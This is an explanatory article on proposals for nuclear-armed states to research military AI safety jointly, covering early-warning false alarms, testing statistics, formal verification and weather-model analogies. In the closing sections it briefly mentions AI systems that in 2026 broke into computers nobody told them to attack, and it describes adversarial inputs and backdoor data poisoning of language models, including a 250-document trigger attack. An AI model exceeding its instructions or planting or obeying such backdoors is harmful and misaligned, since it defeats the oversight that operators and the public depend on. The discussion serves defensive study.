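# Joint Research by Nuclear-Armed States on the Safety and Security of Military AI

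## The proposal and where it came from

Joint research on the safety of military artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposal for nuclear-armed states, including rivals, to work together on technical faults in AI that endanger all of them. Engineers in every country run into the same faults. An AI system behaves unpredictably in conditions its training data did not cover, nobody can fully trace how it reached an answer, and an attacker can deceive or corrupt it. In June 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control, recommended that nuclear-armed states work on such problems together.

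Governments can also deal with military AI by making political pledges, such as a promise that a human will always decide on nuclear use, or by agreeing to limit weapons, for example by banning fully automated launch. Research differs from both because, if it succeeds, it produces a method that anyone can use, such as a test for finding the conditions in which a missile-warning system will fail.

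### Where AI meets nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only the first five, which are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5). The nine held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use, according to SIPRI figures in Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). SIPRI (2026) adds that the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising.

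Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the term's meaning varies by country. In the United States it covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning and directing forces, while in China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems. Under every definition, NC3 serves to warn leaders of an attack in time and to carry out their orders.

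AI can be used at several points, most obviously in early warning. Satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and a machine-learning model (a program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer) could sort real launches from harmless signals. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system failed at this task when it falsely reported incoming American missiles. Disaster did not follow because an officer, Stanislav Petrov, concluded that the alarm made no sense.

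Militaries also use AI to analyse intelligence. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Chinese People's Liberation Army built an intelligence analysis tool by adapting a public language model from the American company Meta. In the nuclear domain, a similar program could search satellite images for an adversary's mobile missile launchers. It might identify launchers where there are none, but even an accurate program would give the adversary reason to fear a disarming strike.

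Decision-support software merges reports from many sensors and offers commanders possible responses. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar whom Su and colleagues cite, worries that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave people doubting its output just when they needed it.

AI can also affect nuclear risk when it is not used in nuclear command. SIPRI (2025) stresses that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so an AI-assisted cyberattack on one of them, meant to win a conventional battle, could look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Missiles have already created a similar ambiguity. During the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's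 prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. AI may also be built into nuclear weapons themselves. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself.

Governments publish little about how far they have brought AI into their nuclear systems. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* describes AI as increasingly present in nuclear command systems. Su and colleagues were more cautious in their October 2025 report, writing that many nuclear-armed states had explored AI for early warning, but that none had yet connected it directly to the networks that would let a state launch before enemy warheads land.

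### Safety, security and escalation

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system's errors, its unexpected behaviour or misuse by its operators. AI security means protecting the system from people who try to deceive, corrupt, steal or take it over. For example, if a model that checks radar data for signs of missiles mistakes a rare weather pattern for an attack, that is a safety failure. If an enemy has slipped false examples into the model's training data so that it overlooks a certain missile, that is a security failure.

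In a crisis, staff may be unable to tell whether a system has malfunctioned or been sabotaged, as an expert warned at one of the workshops behind SIPRI's 2020 proposal. The difference matters because a malfunction calls for patience, while sabotage may mean that a war has begun.

Either failure could escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), the report that contains the proposal, distinguishes two ways this might happen. Accidental escalation results from an action nobody planned, and the report includes here a false alarm that leads to a nuclear launch. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate action that crosses a threshold the attacker did not know the adversary had set. For instance, a state might bomb a radar to win an air battle, unaware that the other side needs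 that radar to detect incoming nuclear missiles.

A workshop participant sketched a case that combines accident and intention. Sensors near Murmansk, where Russia has a major naval base, pick up an unknown object underwater. Russia puts naval and air forces on high alert. American sensors detect this, and American forces go on alert too. The object turns out to be a surveillance drone from a non-nuclear US ally, which had lost control of it and not told Washington.

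Boulanin and colleagues call this a remote possibility. They also find it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and think political tension and poor communication would have to contribute at least as much. So better AI would remove one contributor to such a war, and probably not the largest.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides cooperation into coordination and collaboration, according to how closely the parties work together, though it acknowledges that scholars do not agree on the terms. In coordination, several parties agree on a goal and pursue it separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed shared aims for AI without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, the parties pursue the goal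 together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise.

By this standard, governments that each promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons are coordinating. SIPRI asked for collaboration, which is much harder because people from rival states have to work on the same problem and show one another their results.

### What SIPRI recommended in 2020

The proposal came out of a two-year project with workshops and other events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul. Its participants and authors included people from all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea.

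In their chapter on mitigation, Boulanin and colleagues argue that states have a common interest in joint research on "testing and evaluation methods that could certify that AI systems are safe to use". In their closing recommendations, they widen the aim and argue that nuclear-armed states should "join forces to solve some of the problems" that make AI "highly problematic if not dangerous in the nuclear arena". The recommendations' named examples are AI safety and AI security. The wording that people tend to remember, "collaborating on resolving fundamental AI safety and security problems", comes from SIPRI's press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*. The change from "some of the problems" to "fundamental" ones matters because a few laboratories could take on a shared test for machine-learning systems, while the fundamental problems of AI safety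 make up an entire research field.

Part of the case for joint research is that the risks are connected. AI itself is unpredictable, unreliable and open to attack. Military use adds faster warfare and doubt about what an opponent's machines can do, and nuclear use adds the fear of losing the ability to strike back. Boulanin and colleagues observe that making machine learning in general less opaque would also give people better control of military systems. They add that states alone are unlikely to fix the general faults, and that universities and companies would have to take part. Though they do not go this far, if a fault also occurs in civilian AI, researchers can study it without discussing any state's weapons, so the most useful joint work might be the least secret.

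States also have a selfish reason to help their rivals make military AI safe, because a rival may deploy it too soon. In 2020 no reliable method existed for verifying that a machine-learning system was safe, and Boulanin and colleagues advised states to keep such systems out of the most critical parts of their nuclear forces until one did. They did not expect every state to wait, since a government that hopes for an edge over its competitors may lower its standards. If its warning system then failed, that government could mistakenly launch missiles at another country.

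One Russian expert at the workshops found the danger less pressing, remarking that incidents like Petrov's "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert guard against them by cross-checking several systems before anyone authorises a launch. Others answered that some states lack the money or the will for such precautions, and North Korea came up repeatedly. Cross-checking is a good safeguard, and SIPRI also recommended it, using algorithms trained on different data to do the same task. But it protects only to the extent that the algorithms fail independently, which researchers would have to test.

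The state of arms control was a more tactical reason for the proposal. Treaties take years or decades to negotiate, and workshop participants generally thought one on AI premature. A state can adopt its own safeguards quickly, but it can also drop them quickly. Boulanin and colleagues saw confidence-building measures as a compromise. These are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their forces, and they included scientific cooperation among them, along with expert dialogue and contacts between militaries. They suggested joint work on testing methods and on keeping certain AI tools away from terrorists. They also mentioned joint work on friend-or-foe identification for underwater vehicles, which would have helped in the Murmansk story, but thought it less likely to happen.

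Joint research was one of several measures SIPRI recommended. It also urged governments to agree on what the risks are, publish more about their military AI, explore together how AI might help arms control (in verifying treaties, for example) and set concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces. The clearest candidate for a limit was fully automated nuclear command, which made every workshop participant uncomfortable. Such a ban would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to read the code of a nuclear command system, and Boulanin and colleagues thought it unlikely that any state would let them.

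A jointly developed test avoids that difficulty because each state can apply it in private. That privacy also means nobody outside the state will know whether it used the test.

The proposal has little detail for one that has attracted so much interest. Boulanin and colleagues gave it a few sentences and did not explain how rivals could run an experiment together without exposing their weapons.

### The CSET brief and SIPRI's later papers

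A few months before SIPRI's report, Imbrie and Kania had made a similar case in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They wrote for American policymakers and had the United States, China and Russia in mind. Like SIPRI, they worried that armed forces would field untested systems in a rush to get ahead. They acknowledged more openly than SIPRI that safety research could help a rival, because safer AI is also more reliable and can be put into weapons sooner.

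A companion article from CSET lays out the steps in order, starting with common definitions. These matter because, according to CSET, the Chinese approach to AI safety appears to cover effects on social stability as well as technical reliability, so two delegations could agree to work on "AI safety" and mean different things by it. Joint projects would come next, on narrow topics such as standards for checking the systems in autonomous vehicles.

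Meanwhile, unofficial experts and officials would discuss concrete research problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the job the score was meant to measure. Others are robustness when conditions change and how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check piece by piece.

If all that went well, the rivals could open channels for sharing research that makes unintended use less likely, such as work on failsafe mechanisms or algorithms that supervise other algorithms. CSET cites as a precedent the American offer, during the Cold War, to share the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. CSET proposes a fuller research agenda than SIPRI does, but is also more cautious. It warns that the exchange could be one-sided, and wants participants to guard against espionage.

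SIPRI returned to the subject in March 2025, when Su and colleagues surveyed what governments had agreed on military AI and found no framework devoted solely to its use in nuclear weapons. Of the five documents they compared, only the 2024 Blueprint for Action explicitly addressed the security of AI systems against deliberate attacks. The Blueprint came from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI.

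They proposed that states set national testing standards, agree on methods for red teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) and later exchange the results. States could also cooperate on detecting data poisoning, the corruption of training data to make the finished system misbehave. As a first joint project, they suggested protecting AI systems from interference by non-state groups, an adversary all governments share.

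SIPRI's June paper on shared equipment widened the scope beyond nuclear systems themselves. In October, Su, Wan and colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states jointly identify which attributes of AI they find destabilising and how each would appear in the different functions of nuclear command. They also suggested common frameworks for assessing AI risks across the nuclear enterprise and, eventually, common standards for safety and performance.

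The idea has become more concrete since 2020, but some proposals now start with states that are already on good terms. The March paper proposes that "like-minded states" do the early work on testing standards, and the October report proposes common risk frameworks for nuclear-armed states that already cooperate on strategy. This is understandable, because states guard nuclear data closely and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts what they may do with others on nuclear weapons. Still, a standard shared by the United Kingdom and the United States does not by itself address false alarms in Russia. It is at least possible to bring rivals together. SIPRI drew diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states to a Stockholm workshop on military AI and nuclear escalation.

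### Why a promise of human control is not enough

So far, governments have put most of their effort into a pledge. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Pakistan endorsed the same wording at the 2024 REAIM summit, and that November the Chinese and American presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other four nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea, had taken no clear official position by October 2025.

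Such a pledge usefully rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but it does much less about what happens before the decision. A president with a few minutes to respond relies on a summary from officers, who are reading a display that software produced from sensor data. If AI anywhere in that chain makes an error, or an enemy has tampered with it, a human will still make the decision, as the pledge requires, based on false information. The word "informing" in the 2022 text begins to address this stage, but putting a person next to the software does not give that person a way to check it.

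Boulanin and colleagues draw the lesson from Petrov's case that a human in the loop can catch a system's error. But they add that human supervision is "not a panacea", and cite the American Patriot missile-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq even though it had human operators.

Some of their workshop participants feared that better machines would make a rescue like Petrov's less likely. Operators trust a warning system more when it detects more than its predecessor, and they see less need to verify its warnings. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Su, Wan and colleagues think it could even lead people to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgement. Operators can also make the opposite error and dismiss a correct warning.

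Petrov could doubt his screen because what it showed made no sense to him. To do the same with a machine-learning system, an officer needs to know where that system tends to go wrong. Testing might provide that knowledge, which a pledge cannot, but tests of a nuclear warning system have to cover events that have almost never happened.

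## Making AI reliable for events that almost never happen

A developer who wants a machine-learning model to recognise cats can collect millions of photographs, hold some back from training, and use those to measure how often the model is wrong. No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so a developer who wants a model to recognise a nuclear missile attack has no real examples to train or test it on.

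### What a warning model could learn from

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and have recorded many launches, including the Iraqi Scud missiles of the 1991 Gulf War, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). These records show what single missiles look like, but a large attack might come from several places at once, with jamming or strikes on the satellites. Developers can only simulate such an attack, and the simulation will reflect its programmers' assumptions about the enemy's plans. A model that scores well on simulated attacks may therefore not recognise a real one.

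Distribution shift is a gap between the data a system was trained or tested on and the conditions it meets in use. Every deployed model faces some of it. In missile warning, the adversary also has a reason to create it, because an attacker who wants surprise will avoid the pattern the defender expects.

Boulanin and colleagues describe a second possible use, in which a model searches intelligence data for signs that a state is preparing an attack. This looks even harder than detecting a missile launch, because preparations for war have no fixed signature like the heat of a rising missile, and a government can hide or fake them.

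Warning systems also have very little time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine can take less, so designers cannot make a system reliable just by having it collect data for longer. Even small delays matter, and reducing false signals can cause them. American warning satellites use wavelengths that the lower atmosphere absorbs, which blocks most of the sunlight reflected from clouds that could cause false signals. The same absorption hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, which delays detection by about a minute, according to Forden and colleagues.

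Engineers wrote that filter as explicit rules, which other engineers can read. A learned filter might be more accurate, but as Avin and Amadae point out in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019), nobody can scrutinise learned behaviour to the same degree. Confidence in a learned filter therefore has to come from evidence other than inspection.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

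On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president on board.

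The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of what happened in Washington. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke to a phone call reporting 250 missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems had detected no launches.

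Software simulating a Soviet attack had passed from a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how it had happened. A short military history, *November 9, 1979*, says that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

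NORAD then built a separate site for developing and testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That removed one route for false data. GAO later testified to Congress, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events had continued.

On 26 September 1983, a satellite in the Soviet Oko system registered sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as a missile launch. The designers had anticipated such reflections, but the program meant to filter them out failed, RFE/RL reports. The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that the United States would start a war with a barrage, not five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual.

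The blog Russian strategic nuclear forces (2022) doubts the common claim that Petrov saved the world. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and by the blog's account the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil before it launched anything. The worst likely result was a preliminary order to make the forces ready. But Boulanin and colleagues write that both superpowers developed launch-on-warning postures, so historians have not settled how close the alarm came to starting a nuclear war.

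Petrov's reasoning would be difficult to build into a machine because it relied on an assumption about the enemy, that nobody starts a war with five missiles. The assumption was sensible in 1983, but a model that relied on it would classify a small strike aimed at a country's leaders as a false alarm.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate model will produce mostly false alarms if the event it is built to detect is rare enough. Suppose a model assesses sensor data once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and each assessment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a false alarm. Assume also that the model never misses a real attack and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000.

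On average the model will produce 8,760 × 0.00001 = 0.0876 false alarms a year, or about one every eleven years. It will produce 0.001 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0876) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. Nearly 99 alarms in 100 are false, from a model that is right in 99,999 peaceful hours out of 100,000. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about 1 in 8.8 million per assessment.

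The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody knows. If leaders in a severe crisis put it at 1 in 10 for the year, that estimate would imply a 53% chance that the same alarm from the same model was real. Leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously when war is more likely, but fear can inflate their estimate. A crisis also brings more flights, more exercises and perhaps jamming, which could make false alarms more frequent when people are most inclined to believe them.

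American records from the period show how often officers had to evaluate warning signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the conferences that command posts held for this purpose. Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were 3,703 routine conferences. There were also 147 about possible threats to North America, nearly two a week. Four cases went up to the next level. Two were computer faults, one was a spent rocket body that a radar misidentified as a missile, and one was a real Soviet training launch. No case ever reached the final level, which brings in the president.

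So the officers had plenty of practice dismissing signals and none confirming an attack. A model trained on their decisions would have learned to dismiss signals but not to confirm an attack.

### How much testing would be enough

The false-alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 in the example was an assumption. Testers can use the statistical "rule of three" to show that a real model is that good. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in 3/p trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

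For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. At one assessment an hour, 300,000 trials take 34 years.

Testers could go faster by replaying recorded data. Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia processed its satellite data on the ground and so could keep a detailed record of the Earth's background, while American satellites discarded most of that information. Such an archive is excellent for testing false alarms because its clouds and reflections are real. But the trials must be independent, and consecutive hours share the same weather, season and satellite, so the 8,760 hours in a year of recordings provide far fewer trials than that. Retraining also changes the model, so strictly speaking the count must then start again.

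Missed attacks are a worse problem. To show that a model misses fewer than 1 attack in 100, a tester needs about 300 independent attacks, all of which must come from a simulator. The resulting confidence level applies only to simulated attacks and does not measure how closely they resemble a real one.

### What cross-checking adds

The Russian expert at the workshops behind the 2020 proposal trusted cross-checking to catch false alarms, and the arithmetic partly supports that view. The American design requires evidence from two different physical effects. Satellites detect a missile's heat, and radars then track the object. If each system fails once in 100,000 assessments, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same assessment once in 10 billion, which would nearly eliminate the problem of false alarms.

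Now suppose that 5% of each system's failures have a cause that affects both. The chance of a joint failure is then about 0.05 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 2 million, which is 5,000 times higher. Combined with the earlier assumptions about attacks and hourly assessments, the figures look like this:

| Arrangement | Chance of a false alarm per assessment | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
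|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 1.1% |
| Two systems, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 2 million | 230 years | 19% |
| Two fully independent systems | 1 in 10 billion | 1.1 million years | 99.9% |

Cross-checking is clearly worth having, even with shared causes. But nearly all of the remaining risk comes from that 5%, and improving either system separately does little to reduce it. Adding a third system does not help either if the same cause affects all three. Cross-checking also misses more attacks, a drawback the table omits because it assumes perfect detection. If each system independently detects 95% of attacks, requiring both to agree will catch only about 90%.

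Comparing the displays at different command posts helped expose one false alarm at NORAD but not another. On 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and then more. A faulty circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages was randomly replacing zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes the command posts concluded that the data was wrong, because the sensors showed nothing and each post was receiving different numbers. In November 1979, the same simulated data had reached all the posts, so the fact that they displayed the same attack was not evidence that it was real. Officers had to check the raw data from satellites and radars, which the simulation had not affected.

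Machine learning could introduce common causes of failure that are harder to spot than a shared cable. A model that reads satellite data and one that reads radar data might make the same mistake because developers trained both on the same simulated attacks or adapted both from the same public model. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure as one of three main factors in how dangerous a nuclear-related use would be. The 5% in the example is an assumption, and at 20%, joint failures would occur once in 500,000 assessments.

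Some states may also have fewer sources to cross-check a warning against. The blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported in December 2025 that the space segment of Russia's warning system was "not in good shape", though a post in January 2026 suggested that the satellites might still be working.

### What weather forecasting shows about unfamiliar events

Weather forecasting lets researchers test how learned models handle unprecedented events without waiting for a nuclear attack. Forecasters have decades of data, record-breaking weather occurs somewhere every year, and physics-based models provide a comparison that does not depend on past examples of similar weather.

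Early tests of AI models on extreme weather were discouraging. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most powerful class. Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models underestimated how often weather records would be broken and by how much, and that the models did worse when records were broken by wider margins.

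Those three models each gave a single forecast. Developers had trained them to minimise squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and an average is milder than the extremes. Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of different forecasts. If 6 of 60 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 10%.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared weather forecasts for 2022 from four AI ensembles with those from the leading European physics-based ensemble, made two to ten days ahead. They defined the record as the most extreme value for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2021, then tested thresholds increasingly far beyond it. Their scoring penalised false alarms as well as misses. The AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold at almost every threshold and lead time.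 For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

A warning system should also give accurate probabilities. Forecasters call a system calibrated if events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested calibration for record heat in 2022. Three days ahead, records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics ensemble predicted, and 0.97 times as often as the AI model WeatherNext 2 predicted. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

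A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's complete misses to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records. A low miss rate alone is therefore a poor test, because a system can achieve it by raising the alarm too often.

The two studies have conflicting results on the physics ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme heat records too often, while Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted records too rarely. The results may conflict because the main analyses used different datasets as the record of actual weather. In a separate check on forecasts for 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues showed that changing only this dataset can reverse the ranking of models. Experts can disagree about calibration even when they have the whole planet's weather to check against, so a claim that a model is calibrated for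 nuclear attack deserves little trust.

AI models can also succeed only partly at predicting rare events. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The best AI model predicted the storm's position better than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and its ensembles gave inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

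These experiments show that learned models can sometimes work outside their training data, but they are weaker evidence about missile warning. A record heatwave follows the same physical laws as an ordinary one, so a model that has learned those laws can predict somewhat beyond its examples. Peacetime data contains no comparable regularity that would reveal an enemy's war plan, and an enemy, unlike the weather, may try to deceive the system.

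### What mathematical proof can cover

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Formal verification tries to prove that a model has a stated property for every input within a range, including those nobody has thought of. For a network that classifies images, the property might be that changing any of the pixels by less than a certain amount never changes the answer.

The field holds an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered tools that year, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The largest network in the 2026 problems had 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Others were tiny, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance network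 with five inputs and 13,000 parameters.

One set of problems illustrates the current limits. Its designer took six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier and ran 10,000 checks on each with the tool that later won the competition. After 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks (about 5%) were still undecided. For one network, the share was 14%.

Training a network for these guarantees also lowers its accuracy. One classifier got 83.5% of ordinary images right, but the tool could prove for only 66.0% that the answer was right and would stay the same when each pixel could change by less than 1% of its range. A version of the same network trained to withstand changes of about 3% got 57.2% of ordinary images right, and the tool could prove its answers for 35.5%.

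Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the results gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported. The winning tool did this once and the fourth-place tool 94 times. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Such proofs would be especially useful to governments that do not trust each other's software.

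For nuclear warning, the main difficulty is stating what to prove, because nobody can write a formula that covers every sensor pattern an attack might produce. A proof that small changes to known inputs do not alter the answer is valuable, but it does not cover kinds of events missing from the data. Engineers could still prove some narrower properties, such as that deleting a detected missile from the input never raises the model's estimate of the threat. The competition already includes properties of this type for networks that help run databases.

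### Questions that rivals could study together

Researchers could work on the central problems here with weather data or civilian satellite images.

Joint research could start by studying how well manufactured rare events work as tests. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* withheld 96 extreme episodes, including Hurricane Harvey, from a model's training and then had the model generate storms from their opening conditions. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the conditions that preceded Hurricane Fiona in 2022 until a weather model turned it towards the American coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which indicates a more intense storm. Testers of a warning model could similarly search for the smallest realistic change to a recorded harmless signal that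 sets off an alarm. Nobody knows how well performance on such invented events predicts performance on real ones. Weather researchers can find out as new storms arrive, and missile-warning engineers could use their results to judge how much of a 300,000-trial test they could responsibly simulate.

Shared causes of failure are another good subject for joint research, and rivalry may help here. Engineers in Russia, China and the United States have different data, software and training, so models they build separately for the same public task should be about as independent as models get. If those models still fail on the same cases, governments should expect much less from cross-checking. A common set of problems can attract teams from several nuclear-armed states, as the verification competition did in 2026 with entrants from institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and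 India, though none from Russia or China.

Perhaps the most useful joint project would be to develop models that can flag inputs unlike their training data. A model that can output only "attack" or "no attack" will output one of them even when the input resembles nothing it was trained on. Researchers could remove a class of events from the training data, test the model on those events, and measure how often it flags them as unfamiliar. They would also have to measure how often it flags ordinary data by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 ordinary hour in 1,000, operators would get almost nine such warnings a year and might learn to ignore them.

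They would also have to decide what should happen after the signal. The model could give no assessment and pass the raw data to people, who would then have only minutes to interpret it. But a real attack would also be unfamiliar, so a model that did this with all unfamiliar data would give no assessment in the one case the state built it for.

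## Tampering, theft and AI agents that exceed their instructions

A failure rate from testing applies to inputs that arrive by chance. If a model misreads 1 signal in 100,000, an attacker who can identify and produce that signal may deceive the model every time. Attackers can also corrupt a model during training, tamper with the software around it, or steal a copy and search it for weaknesses in private. The attacker could be a nuclear-armed rival, but a third state or an armed group could also make one nuclear power misjudge another. In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

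### Deceptive inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model reliably gets it wrong. The attacker changes what the sensor records or what the model receives, but not the model itself, so the system appears to the operator to be working normally. A lorry in a satellite photograph, for example, could still look like a lorry to an analyst while the model labels it a missile launcher. An analyst who opened the photograph would notice the mistake, but militaries want such models because they have more photographs than analysts can open.

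Avin and Amadae wrote in 2019 that several years of research had produced no robust solution. Defences that come with a proof still offer only partial protection. In the verification competition, those for image classifiers covered only small changes to each pixel, but an enemy with decoys or jammers can make much larger changes.

A third party that wanted to fake a missile attack would have to deceive infrared satellites and radars simultaneously and consistently. Other targets are easier. Avin and Amadae expect machine learning to enter peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay images or the simulators in which planners test strategies, sooner than nuclear command itself. Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces also tend to get less security scrutiny, because their owners often do not think of them as nuclear. They admit that it is hard to trace a path from one such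 system to an unauthorised launch. It is easier to imagine a false report that a rival has moved its launchers out of their bases, which could do great harm in a crisis.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add corrupted examples to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, which causes it to misbehave.

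In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much corrupted data this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

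Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that share would have been about 155,000 documents of this length. The 250 that sufficed made up 0.00016% of the text. Larger models are therefore no harder to poison, at least in this range. They may be easier, because their developers collect more text from the public web, which gives an attacker more places to leave 250 documents.

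The researchers also trained an existing Meta model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. This result is more relevant to armed forces that adapt public models, as the People's Liberation Army did for its intelligence tool. Such forces could inherit a backdoor from the original developer's data or acquire one from their own, perhaps through a contractor.

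Ordinary testing is a weak defence against backdoors. A model could pass 300,000 trials without a failure and still have a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of them. In a related experiment, where the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, phrases that looked similar to the trigger did not set it off, so a tester could come close and still miss it. Further training on clean data weakened that backdoor, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it.

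Souly and colleagues tested a crude effect, though, making models produce gibberish, and did not try to make one overlook a missile. They also worked with text, while a warning model would learn from sensor records that outsiders can rarely reach. Software that reads news and intelligence reports is at greater risk. A third party could poison public text without choosing a victim, and rival states could end up with the same backdoor in models they believed to be independent. Cross-checking one model against the other would then fail when the trigger appeared.

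### Compromised suppliers

Attackers can also alter a component before the customer receives it, so the operator sees what looks like a routine delivery or update from the usual source. Avin and Amadae suggest that a state might try to become a supplier of parts for its adversary's military systems.

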